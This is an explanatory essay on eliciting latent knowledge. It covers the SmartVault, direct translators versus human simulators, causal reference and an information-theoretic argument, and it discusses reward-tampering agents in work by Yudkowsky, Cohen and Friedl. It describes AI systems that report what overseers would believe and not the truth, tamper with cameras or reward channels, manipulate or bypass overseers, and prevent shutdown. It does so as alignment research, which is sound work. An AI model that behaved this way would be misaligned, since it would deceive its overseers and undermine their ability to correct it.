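# Why tracing the causes of human labels tends to select what the human believes instead of the fact

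## The predictor, the reporter and the causal rule for fixing reference

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what its internal model of the world contains, including facts that the people asking cannot observe. A system that learns to forecast events may build a model with a vast number of internal variables, none of which has an English name. Before the system can answer "Is the diamond in the room?", something has to determine which part of the model the phrase "the diamond is in the room" refers to. Philosophers have long asked the same question about human words. One of their answers, the causal theory of reference, suggests that a phrase should refer to whatever in the model best explains why people use it as they do. But people's beliefs about the diamond also explain what they say about it.

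### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, introduced the problem through an imaginary security system called the SmartVault. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond, and a camera films the room. The owners can see the footage but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they train an AI system to do it. The central part of this system is a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. A search procedure tries many sequences, and the vault carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

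Two sequences of actions can lead to the same good-looking forecast footage, even though one keeps the diamond safe and the other lets it be taken and either leaves a fake on the pedestal or tampers with the camera. The owners could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues call it dangerous and unstable to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the SmartVault itself.

The predictor, however, must account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly. If it forecasts a picture of a diamond because a thief will put a screen in front of the lens, its internal variables must represent the thief and the screen somewhere. Christiano and colleagues say in this sense that the predictor "knows" about the theft. They have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on informal signs that a system knows the answer to a question. The question should be about something in the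 world with observable effects, and the system should be able to predict how people talk about that thing. Some feature of its computation should also track the fact reliably and improve its forecasts by doing so.

To get at this knowledge, they add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". Its training data come from easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does, and any tampering it attempts is crude enough for them to spot. A person studies the video and the actions, and their answer to the question becomes a label. Training then adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in the easy cases will also do so in cases where no person could tell what had happened.

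### From the diamond to the label

A causal graph makes the route from the diamond to the label explicit. It consists of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first, and the arrows never form a loop. For the SmartVault's labels the graph is a chain:

W → E → B → A

W is the fact, here whether the diamond is in the room. E is the evidence the human sees, namely the video and the list of actions. B is the belief the human forms from that evidence, and A is the answer the human gives. The arrows run from W through E and B to A. To intervene on a variable is to set it by hand and recompute everything downstream of it. Removing the diamond changes the footage, the belief and the answer, unless someone has interfered with the camera. Changing the belief by hypnosis changes the answer but doesn't move the diamond.

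Tampering makes the footage E depend on what someone has done to the camera as well as on the diamond, so the same footage can occur whether the diamond is there or the pedestal is empty. Because B depends on W only through E, the human forms the same belief in both cases.

Trainers cannot avoid this arrangement, because they cannot reward an answer for matching a fact they cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem in causal graphs, where no arrow runs directly from the hidden fact to the training signal.

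*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, imagines one person placing objects in front of a webcam while another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. The causal chain runs from the strawberry farm to the strawberry in front of the webcam, then to the second person's sight of it, her classification of it and the pressed button. Any attempt to teach by labelled examples involves a chain much like this one. The trainers mean to point at the strawberry, but the second person will also press the button for a plastic strawberry that fools her.

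### The direct translator and the human simulator

To see what a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. This is a graph of this kind with probabilities attached, in which fixing the values of some variables changes the probabilities of the others. Real neural networks are messier, but the researchers argue that a training method should work in this simple case too, and that the mess is unlikely to make honest reporting easier.

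The intended reporter is the direct translator. The predictor first takes the footage so far and the proposed actions as given, and infers the probable values of all its other variables. The translator then converts those values into the human's concepts. Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human thinks of the diamond's location as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond among the points and answers with the human's category that covers its location.

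The human simulator starts from the same predictor but keeps only the footage, including the forecast part, and the actions. It feeds these into a copy of the human's Bayes net and answers with what someone using that net would conclude. Christiano and colleagues say that the translator fills in what the human *should* believe, while the simulator fills in what the human *would* believe on seeing that video and those actions. The researcher TurnTrout points out that training does not eliminate the simulator because the simulator reproduces the process that made the labels.

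Take three burglaries.

| What happens | Diamond in the room (W)? | Footage (E) | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber at the door | Yes | Diamond on pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The robber carries the diamond out in full view | No | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| The robber puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, then takes the diamond | No | Diamond on pedestal | "No" | "Yes" |

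The training data contains only easy cases, such as the burglary at the door and the open theft, and the two reporters give identical answers to these. Their answers differ in the case of the screen. If the screen is good enough, the simulator's "yes" accurately reports what a person would think but is wrong about the diamond.

A simulator can compute the belief a human would form even if nobody watches the forecast footage and the vault never carries out the plan. B can therefore be calculated from E even when nobody holds that belief. Similarly, a chess program can compute the reply an opponent would make in a position that never arises.

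Friedl and colleagues use the broader term "evaluation simulator" for a system that answers as its evaluator would, whether the evaluator is a person or some other checking mechanism. The original terms, "direct translator" and "human simulator", are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under varying qualities of oversight, uses them to frame its problem.

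### A simulator that reasons better than people do

The human simulator does more than copy human carelessness, so more careful labelling may not expose it. Christiano and colleagues test this by improving the labels. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then supplies the label, knowing what was done. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer now gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

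The improved labels give the direct translator no advantage over a better simulator. This simulator keeps the human's concepts but makes the best inferences it can with them, working through the possible weaknesses until it reaches number 9. Perfect inference would take too much computation, so it sometimes misses things. But Christiano and colleagues argue that it misses the operator's trick only where the predictor has missed it too, and there the direct translator also fails.

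AI assistance can improve the labels further. Christiano and colleagues suppose, generously, that honest AI assistants help the humans learn, run experiments and extend their own model of the world before they label anything. A reporter that simulates these humans then reasons inside the best model that humans and assistants could reach together, but it still lacks any knowledge that only the predictor acquired. Such a gap is plausible because training rewards the predictor for accurate forecasts, whether or not anyone can explain them, and explaining them may take far more computation than making them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an attack that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocuous to a human. The direct translator reports the tampering, but the simulator answers that the diamond is safe because it finds nothing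 suspicious in any terms that a human could have supplied.

B can therefore be anything from one tired labeller's hunch to the considered judgment of a well-advised expert, but it is always a conclusion drawn from E.

### Reference without a correct description

In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argues against the view that a name refers to whoever fits the description its users have in mind. All many people have heard about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that an unknown man named Schmidt did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the description view, these people would be referring to Schmidt when they say "Gödel", which Kripke thinks is plainly wrong. In his own picture, an initial "baptism" attaches the name to the man, and speakers pass it on, each intending to use it as the previous one did. The actual chain settles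 the reference, even if a speaker has forgotten it or remembers it wrongly. Kripke calls this a better picture rather than a full theory, partly because some causal chains do not carry reference. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, his use of the name is causally connected to the emperor but refers to the aardvark.

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, made a parallel case for words that name substances. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical formula, XYZ, and can't be told from water in ordinary conditions. In 1750 no one on either planet knew the chemistry, so an Earth speaker and his double could have shared every thought about "water", yet the Earth speaker's word referred to H2O and the double's to XYZ. Putnam argued that a speaker who points at a glass and says "this is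 water" means whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and that finding out what counts as the same may take any amount of research. An Earth speaker of 1750 would therefore have been mistaken in calling a bucket of XYZ "water", as he would have done.

This result is attractive for anyone trying to question an AI system. People are in roughly the same position with a powerful predictor as the speakers of 1750 were with modern chemistry. They think of solid objects in rooms, while the predictor may work with atoms, or with variables for which no human has a word. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) names learning to map between people's model of the world and the predictor's as the core difficulty. (Friedl and colleagues set it aside by assuming that the developers and the system share one set of variables.) If reference needed a correct description, people would have to describe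 atoms to ask about diamonds. On the causal account, they only need the right causal relation to diamonds, and labelled examples look like a way to establish it. *Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong*, a LessWrong post, treats a set of labelled examples as an attempt to point at something that the AI should then identify.

### The causal-explanatory rule

One of Kripke's examples comes close to a procedure. On his telling, the astronomer Leverrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, by letting the name stand for whichever planet was causing certain discrepancies in the orbits of other planets. He could have been wrong about most of the planet's properties and still have named that planet. The causal-explanatory rule treats human answers as the discrepancies and searches the predictor's model for their cause:

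The causal rule determines what a human phrase refers to from the answers that people gave about it in n situations. The candidates are all the variables in the predictor's model and any quantity computable from them. The phrase refers to the candidate X whose values across the n situations best explain the answers. When asked about the phrase in a new situation, the reporter gives the value of X there.

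The simplest definition of "best explain" is predictive, so that X explains the answers to the extent that knowing X makes them probable. If we treat the situations as independent, the rule selects the X that maximises P(a₁ | x₁) × … × P(aₙ | xₙ), where xᵢ is the value of X in situation i and aᵢ is the answer there. Theorists of reference disagree about whether a good explanation must do more than predict well.

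The candidates include both B and W, in whatever form the predictor represents W, perhaps as a complicated function of atomic positions. A predictor that models the people around it may have a variable for what they believe. Even a predictor that models no people forecasts E, from which a program can calculate the belief a human would form.

The diamond's presence normally explains why people say it is there, and it is what they mean to talk about. Their belief also explains why they say so, and because it comes right before the answer in the causal chain, it still matches the answers when the footage misleads. (Arbital's article holds that, for a sufficiently capable AI, concepts further downstream classify the training examples better.) If the rule returns W, the reporter it defines is the direct translator, and a person fooled by the screen is mistaken, like the speaker in 1750 who calls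 his bucket of XYZ "water". If it returns B, the reporter is the human simulator. "The diamond is in the room" then means that a human would think so, and the person fooled by the screen has said something true.

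## Why the human's belief predicts the answers better than the fact does

If the causal-explanatory rule judges candidates only by how well they predict the answers, the belief B does better than the fact W, whatever the question is about, because B is closer to the answer A in the chain W → E → B → A. A short calculation gives the margin in bits per label.

### Screening off

Once you know what a labeller believed, learning where the diamond really was doesn't help you guess her answer. If she thought it was on the pedestal, she said so unless she misspoke, and the diamond's true location doesn't affect how likely she was to misspeak. The belief therefore screens off the fact from the answer, which in symbols is P(a | b, w) = P(a | b) for all values of the answer a, the belief b and the fact w. The fact does not screen off the belief, because someone who knows that the diamond was gone can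 still improve their guess by learning that the labeller thought it was there.

B has to be the belief of whoever gives the final label. If an owner sometimes opened the vault and corrected the labels, the first labeller's belief would no longer screen off the fact. The owner's belief would do so instead, because an owner who looks inside can also mistake a good fake for the diamond.

The entropy H(A) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer A is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(A|X) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the variable X. The difference, I(X;A) = H(A) − H(A|X), is the mutual information between X and the answer.

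These quantities track the rule's score, which is the product of the probabilities that a candidate's values give to the n answers. As the number of labels grows, the base-2 logarithm of that product, divided by n, approaches −H(A|X). The candidate with the largest product therefore has the smallest H(A|X) and, since H(A) is the same for every candidate, the largest I(X;A).

The information that W and B together carry about A can be added up in either order:

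I(B;A) + I(W;A|B) = I(W;A) + I(A;B|W)

The term I(W;A|B) is what the fact reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the belief. Screening off makes it zero, which leaves:

I(B;A) = I(W;A) + I(A;B|W)

Mutual information is never negative, so I(W;A) is at most I(B;A). This is the data-processing inequality, which in general says that a variable further from A along a chain cannot carry more information about A than a nearer one. Subtracting both sides from H(A) gives the exact gap:

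H(A|W) − H(A|B) = I(A;B|W)

The right-hand side is the information the labeller's belief gives about the answer beyond what the fact gives. It is zero if her belief always matches the fact. It is positive whenever she sometimes gets the fact wrong and her answers depend on what she believes.

The evidence E lies between W and B, so it can't predict the answers better than the belief does either. It predicts them equally well if the labeller always draws the same conclusion from the same footage. In that case, a reporter that reads only the footage can do as well as one that reads a variable for her belief, if it works out from the footage what she would conclude.

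### A worked example

Let the diamond be in the room half the time, and let the labeller's belief match the fact 95% of the time. No thief is needed for the other 5%, since bad light or a lapse of attention will do. Let her answer match her belief 99% of the time, with the slips unrelated to anything else. The answer matches the fact when both links hold or when both fail:

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941

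A yes-or-no variable that goes one way with probability p has entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). Someone who guesses the answer from the belief is wrong 1% of the time, so H(A|B) = h(0.01), or about 0.081 bits. Someone who guesses it from the fact is wrong 5.9% of the time, so H(A|W) = h(0.059), or about 0.323 bits. The gap, computed before rounding, is about 0.243 bits per label.

We can explain the gap by comparing two hypotheses about the labels. The fact hypothesis is that answers match the fact 94.1% of the time, and the belief hypothesis is that they match the belief 99% of the time. Under each hypothesis, encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the hypothesis assigns to that label. A label with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a less probable label takes more. The table shows the expected total bits for 10,000 labels.

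| What happened | Number of labels | Cost to the fact hypothesis (bits) | Cost to the belief hypothesis (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief true, answer follows it | 9,405 | 825 | 136 |
| Belief false, answer follows it | 495 | 2,021 | 7 |
| Belief true, answer slips | 95 | 388 | 631 |
| Belief false, answer slips | 5 | 0 | 33 |

The fact hypothesis uses most of its bits to encode the 495 labels on which the labeller was mistaken and said what she thought. Each takes about 4.1 bits under the fact hypothesis and almost none under the belief hypothesis. The belief hypothesis does worse on the slips, but there are only 100 of them.

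Models that give probabilities are commonly trained to minimize the average of these penalties. A direct translator therefore gets its largest penalties on the labels where it is right and the labeller is wrong. Christiano and colleagues make the same point without numbers, arguing that if the human ever makes a mistake, training will favor the human simulator, which copies the mistake.

### The price of a longer hypothesis

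A rule that also counted the length of each hypothesis's description might still select the fact. Suppose the belief hypothesis takes 1,000 more bits to describe, because it has to include something about how people form beliefs from video. A standard way to trade simplicity against fit is to add the length of a hypothesis's description to the number of bits needed to encode the labels under it. Leaving out the description the two hypotheses share, the total after n labels is 0.323n bits for the fact hypothesis and 1,000 + 0.081n bits for the belief hypothesis. The totals are equal at about 4,100 labels (1,000 / 0.243). After 10,000 labels they are about 3,230 and 1,810 bits, and the belief hypothesis's lead keeps growing.

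With 1,000 extra bits, the belief hypothesis starts at odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against. Its odds then double about once every four labels.

More careful labelling delays the crossover. If the labeller's belief matched the fact 99.9% of the time instead of 95%, the gap would shrink to about 0.0064 bits, and the belief hypothesis would need roughly 156,000 labels to catch up. Any steady rate of mistakes, however low, produces a crossover given enough labels. With no mistakes, the gap is zero and the labels fit both hypotheses equally well. Most of Christiano and colleagues' report and the theorems of Friedl and colleagues concern this case.

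The figure of 1,000 bits is only an assumption, and the true difference could be far larger or have the opposite sign. Intuitively, a direct translator should be shorter than a human simulator, because it only has to specify how each concept appears in the predictor's model, while the simulator has to specify the human's whole model of the world, including the relations between its concepts. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator's length depends only on the human's model, whereas the translator's can grow with the predictor's. In their example, a translator that must say how many people are in a room is fairly easy to specify if the predictor describes the room in rigid bodies, but harder if it uses molecules, and harder still with atoms and then fields. At some point the translator may take longer to describe than the simulator, and the belief hypothesis is then favored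 from the first label.

### The strawberry and the banana peel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, made this argument on Arbital's page about pointing and fingers, which he last edited in September 2016, five years before the SmartVault example appeared. Christiano and colleagues credit the idea to him and call it essentially the same counterexample as their human simulator. In their view, he worries mainly about flawed labels and about the AI's model containing the human overseer, while they worry mainly that the human's model may be the simpler thing to learn.

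The AI in Yudkowsky's example has to act as well as answer. Its task is to get a strawberry onto the pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, User1 places the objects and User2 presses a button. The concept of a strawberry fits their examples, but so do several others, including "objects which come from strawberry farms", "objects which cause User2 to think that something is a strawberry", and any chain of events that ends with a press of the button.

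User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Facts about strawberries and farms don't explain this label, and neither do User2's beliefs, since she never thought the scarf was a strawberry. An AI that tries to predict the labels as accurately as possible has to learn that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor.

Selecting purely for prediction therefore leads past the belief to variables further downstream. If we add User2's hand movement M to the chain, so that it ends B → M → A, the data-processing inequality gives I(B;A) ≤ I(M;A). The pressed button predicts the label perfectly because it is the label, so H(A|A) = 0. Arbital explains why moving downstream loses no accuracy. A concept defined by force on the button already takes account of strawberries, to the extent that strawberry-shaped things cause people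 to press it, but a concept defined by strawberries can't take account of banana peels.

Still, most of the improvement in the worked example comes from replacing the fact with the belief. Someone who knows the fact is left with 0.323 bits of uncertainty about each answer. Learning the belief removes 0.243 bits, three-quarters of that uncertainty. Knowing everything that happens between the belief and the button can remove only the other 0.081. If a hypothesis about the hand took 1,000 more bits to describe than the belief hypothesis, it would need about 12,400 labels to overtake it, even if something in the AI's model, such as the peel on the floor, made every slip predictable.

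This proportion depends on the labeller. In the example, she misjudges the footage five times as often as she presses the wrong button. If she misjudged it only once in 1,000 cases and still pressed the wrong button once in 100, the belief would account for only about 7% of the available gain, and the rest would come from the hand and the button.

Yudkowsky's claim that downstream concepts classify better holds only if the AI understands those parts of the chain. In the worked example, if the AI can only guess the labeller's belief, and its errors are unrelated to anything else, its guess predicts the answers better than the fact does only if it is right more than 95% of the time. On those numbers, an AI that understood strawberries well but people badly would learn the intended concept. Arbital warns that this could make a system look safe during development. The concept based on User2's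 psychology would begin to predict the answers better only after the AI had learned enough about her.

For a reporter in the SmartVault, it hardly matters whether the rule returns the human's belief or the button press. Either way, the reporter says the diamond is safe when a screen in front of the camera shows it on the pedestal. For an AI that acts, the two lead to different behaviour. If "strawberry" means what User2 would take for a strawberry, a convincing plastic one fulfils the task. If it means whatever gets the button pressed, a small robot that sprouts legs, runs to the button and presses it also fulfils the task. Adding a third person with an override button would only lengthen the causal chain, because the AI could model that person too, and then manipulate or bypass them.

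Nor can the AI settle the matter by trying things out. If it makes the plastic strawberry and watches what happens, User2 presses the button. If it presses the button itself in a case where User2 sees no strawberry, the positive label still arrives, and the result favours the button over the belief. Arbital observes that such an experiment interferes with the very channel that was meant to tell the AI what people wanted. (The page also sketches remedies, most of which try to keep the learned concept from passing through User2.)

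### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, applied the problem of experiments to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent chooses actions to increase a numerical reward. They analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and find that it can never tell a message from the thing the message is about. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

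Cohen explains the reasoning in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. To set aside the difficulty of measuring how good the world is, he imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

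Two models of where the reward comes from fit the agent's experience: a distal model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, and a proximal model, in which it equals the number the camera sees. The names come from the "problem of distal content" in philosophy, the puzzle of how a thought or perception can be about a distant object rather than something nearer in the causal chain, such as the light reaching the eye. An agent that adopts the distal model has to improve the world to maximise its reward, while one that adopts the proximal model only needs to control what the camera sees.

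One of these models corresponds to the fact and the other to something downstream of it, but the agent starts in a different position from the labeller's reporter. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two models predict every past reward equally well, and the gap in the last formula is zero. In the worked example, the labeller's mistakes made the two hypotheses predict different answers. Cohen's agent can create the disagreement itself by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then follows the paper, which falsifies the distal model.

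A deliberate test of this kind is far more informative than a label that has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong. Suppose the distal model allows a one-in-1,000 chance that the camera reads any particular wrong number. Each trial with the paper then adds about 10 bits to the description length under the distal model and almost nothing under the proximal model. About 100 trials would make up a difference of 1,000 bits, which took about 4,100 examples with the labels.

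The chain continues past the camera. In a still more proximal model, the reward equals the number sent down a wire after the program has read it, and in others it equals the value in a cell of the computer's memory. Asked why an agent wouldn't just overwrite that cell, Cohen replied that people might notice and shut the computer down. Under any of these models, an agent planning for the long run would also have to prevent people from interfering.

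The agent will run the test only if it takes the proximal model seriously, and Cohen says that an agent confined to chess probably wouldn't. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler model than one that includes a planet, a computer simulating a chess game and some physical way of getting the reward without winning. An agent that planned sensibly would not spend time on the second model, and it would have few ways of testing it by moving pieces on a board. Here too, the proximal model takes so much more to describe that the evidence never makes up the difference. Cohen expects the difference to shrink for an agent that works in the real world. Such an agent has to understand cameras and computers anyway to do its job, so it needs little extra to represent the idea that its reward comes through one.

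In the Hear This Idea interview, a host suggests teaching the agent the difference by covering the camera a few times in training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen answers that people would need some way to signal this, such as a button. The proximal model would then become "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which fits the new data as well as the distal model does. This makes the proximal model slightly longer, while the distal model stays the same. Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether many such complications could make the proximal model so unwieldy that an agent would never consider it.

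The other host raises a more basic objection from an essay by Alex Turner (TurnTrout), which argues that a trained system does not aim at reward. Reward adjusts the system during training, much as a breeder chooses which dogs will have puppies, and the resulting dogs need not care about being chosen or even know that it happens. If so, no agent would compare theories about where its reward comes from. Cohen replies that some tasks require a system to find out its goal while it works. An agent placed in one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should try to do, and it can interfere with that observation. He concedes that a narrowly trained system might simply want to win at chess.

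How often trained systems will behave like Cohen's agent is therefore open to dispute. The argument about labels doesn't depend on the answer, because it doesn't require the reporter to have goals or a theory about its training. Training adjusts the reporter to lower its loss, and the loss is on average 0.243 bits per label lower when the reporter gives the probabilities that follow from the labeller's belief than when it gives those that follow from the fact.

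## What happens when the labels contain no mistakes

When every label is correct, the answer A always equals the fact W, so H(A|W) is zero. The gap I(A;B|W) can't be larger than H(A|W), so it is zero too, and the causal-explanatory rule gives the fact and the belief the same score.

The tie remains if the labeller's beliefs always match the facts but she presses the wrong button once in 100 labels. W and B still have the same value in every case, and both leave 0.081 bits per label unexplained. More labels of the same kind don't break the tie either, so a hypothesis keeps any advantage it had before training, such as the 1,000 bits assumed earlier in favour of the fact.

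Christiano and colleagues think that people could get close to perfect labels. Trainers could count an answer as wrong only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than some alternative. They could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, and drop the question if the labeller becomes unsure. They could also look for the few labels with an unusually large effect on the reporter, and check or discard them. A method that favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect will still favour it when they contain a small number of mistakes. If the labeller is wrong once in a million labels, each mistake counts about 20 bits against the fact hypothesis, so it would take about 50 mistakes to cancel an advantage of 1,000 bits.

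### Agents in causal influence diagrams

Friedl and colleagues prove what can go wrong with and without mistakes in the labels. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with probabilities and three kinds of variable. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables are an agent's choices, and utility variables are what training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. A policy gives the probability of each choice for each possible observation.

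The running example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects all three, but nobody measures it, so the developers can reward a correct answer about the temperature but not one about the sunshine.

A change of circumstances is an intervention that replaces the probabilities of some variables. For example, reports might start to come from a hotter country, or the wind gauge might jam and always read "no wind". Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from every possible intervention to a policy. The agent is robustly capable if, under each intervention, its policy earns the highest expected utility. If the developers check answers about the wind against a second weather station, a robustly capable agent that learns of the jammed gauge will stop repeating "no wind" and infer the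 wind from the other measurements.

An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable, and honest if it gives the value the agent believes most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy makes honest decisions that are sometimes untrue. The two properties coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Even then, trying to reward true answers may not produce honest ones, because developers can only reward answers that their evaluator believes are true, and the evaluation simulator always gives those answers.

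### The two theorems

Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable when, given everything the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the value that is most probably true. The proof is that in such a case the agent earns the reward by matching the verdict, so the verdict is the optimal answer, which a robustly capable agent gives by definition. The agent is also capable enough to know the true value, so it gives an answer it does not believe.

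This condition is stricter than a positive gap in bits because of the words "most probable". Suppose the SmartVault labeller is wrong about 5% of the footage, and the agent sees only the footage. If her errors come from lapses of attention that nothing on screen predicts, she is probably right about any given clip, and an agent that must give a single answer does best by telling the truth. If her errors cluster on one kind of clip, where she is wrong more often than not, the agent does best by repeating her errors on those clips.

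The conclusion is strong partly because robust capability means exact optimality. A single learnable mistake is enough for the theorem, even among a billion correct labels, whereas a real system that ignored it would lose almost nothing. (The theorem also requires that the agent's answer affect nothing that in turn affects its reward. This holds if people label the footage before the reporter answers.)

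Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes under any of the training distributions but would make some under another distribution. The evaluation simulator and an honest agent then perform equally well in training. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce the simulator instead of the honest agent.

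The proof by Friedl and colleagues uses two utility functions. One rewards choosing the value that is most probably true, and the other rewards matching the evaluator. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same policies are optimal for both. An agent that is optimal for the second function under every intervention, in training and outside it, is therefore also optimal for the first during training, and an indifferent strategy may return it. When the evaluator errs, this agent repeats the error. One of their examples is a program that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct verdicts, then has to judge code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

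The proof is short because it relies mostly on the assumption of indifference. In the appendix, a strategy counts as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. A strategy that always produced the honest agent, for reasons nobody understood, would still count as indifferent. The theorem therefore limits what developers can be certain of, but doesn't estimate how often training produces a simulator.

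The other large assumption is that the agent and the developers share a set of variables, and that every question names one of them. The weather AI has a variable for sunshine, and the word "sunshine" refers to it. An honest agent therefore doesn't have to translate between its own concepts and the developers', so the tie arises even in the easiest case for honesty. If the agent has different concepts, an honest agent must also work out how they correspond to the human's, while a simulator can work in the human's own terms. Friedl and colleagues leave open what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

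### Ways of not being indifferent

One way to break the tie is to collect data on which the two reporters disagree. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a method for training an honest persona in a language model that addresses the same problem. If someone who saw only the model's output could have written the training data, the model's easiest strategy is to simulate that reviewer. Another model therefore writes the data after seeing both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions, and it knows which set led to each response, which reviewers who saw only the responses would not know. This is like having a trusted operator label his own tricks in the SmartVault, and it has a similar limit, because it separates the reporters only on facts that the makers of the data already know.

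*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead relies on extrapolation from weaker evaluators to stronger ones, and in use asks the model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center considered proposals of this type in its 2022 contest for solutions to eliciting latent knowledge, and its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals. Suppose trainers use a series of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1) to H(N), and hope that the reporter will generalise to the truth. It may generalise to some H(M) instead, an evaluator better than any in training but still fooled by clever tampering. Tagging each label with its evaluator's number stops the reporter from imitating one good evaluator throughout, because it must also reproduce the weaker evaluators' mistakes. But the reporter may then learn how the data for each number was produced,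 and it could behave badly when given a number that the process could never have produced.

The alternative is to use something other than the answers to choose between reporters that answer identically in training. Every restriction on the chain does this. For instance, a rule that excluded any cause downstream of a human observer would reject B but not W, however well B predicted the labels. Christiano and colleagues begin with a more general preference, adding a penalty to the reporter's loss. Since the two reporters have equal loss when the labels contain no mistakes, even a tiny penalty settles the choice in favor of whichever reporter it penalizes less.

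### The cost of describing the reporter

A penalty on description length fails once the predictor is so large that the direct translator is longer than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. Their predictor keeps track of individual cells. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of a few types of object, such as one that moves diagonally and another that moves straight ahead at twice the speed.

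To say whether the diagonal object is at some location, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up such an object. The simulator needs only the rules by which the humans expect objects to behave. If the objects were larger, each pattern would grow in proportion to the number of cells, but the rules would grow more slowly. Suppose there are ten types of object, a pattern takes one bit per cell, and the rules take a fixed 10,000 bits. The translator is then the shorter program only if each object has fewer than 1,000 cells. Christiano and colleagues also consider a separate reporter for each question, so that each translator needs only one pattern. In this example, that raises the limit to 10,000 cells.

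They concede that physical detail cannot make translation more complex without limit, because the physical world has finite complexity. They worry more about predictors whose concepts differ from ours in kind rather than in level of detail, so that no short rule connects the two.

The simulator may also add less complexity than its full length suggests, because a good predictor has to model people anyway, and a reporter trained together with it would almost inevitably reuse that part. Preventing the reuse would only mean that the reporter needs the full simulator, which may still be shorter than the translator.

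### The cost of computing the answer

Even if the simulator is shorter than the translator, it may be slower. To answer one question, it has to run inference through the human's whole model of the world, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing computation time.

A large predictor weakens this penalty too. In a model with 10¹³ nodes, almost any answer might depend on many of them, and the translator takes time to read them all even if each needs little work. But a simulator that makes the best inferences it can also uses more time on harder problems, while the translator reuses inferences the predictor has already made. So the penalty might favour the translator at any scale, if the training questions are hard enough for the simulator.

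The translator may not be faster than the simulator. If a computer could do exact inference in the human's model, the simulator's running time would have a fixed ceiling, and a sufficiently large predictor would make the translator slower. Exact inference is not feasible in general, since working out the original text of an encrypted message, for example, would take far too long. But the predictor may also be unable to decode a message that the simulator cannot decode, so such a message gives the translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever set of questions could make translation faster, and they consider a penalty on running time more promising than their earlier penalties.

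Trainers could make the simulator do more work by checking its answers against each other and penalising odd patterns. Suppose a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, corrupts the camera 49% of the time. The predictor has learned this, but people think the chance is 1%. The vault really stops the thief 1% of the time, as people believe. After the action, the footage shows a safe diamond about half the time. A person watching it considers a successful defence and a corrupted camera about equally likely, so the simulator reports each in about 25% of all cases, but hardly ever both. If the two were independent, it would report both in about 6% of cases. The direct translator's answers don't show this pattern, because it reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, independently of each other.

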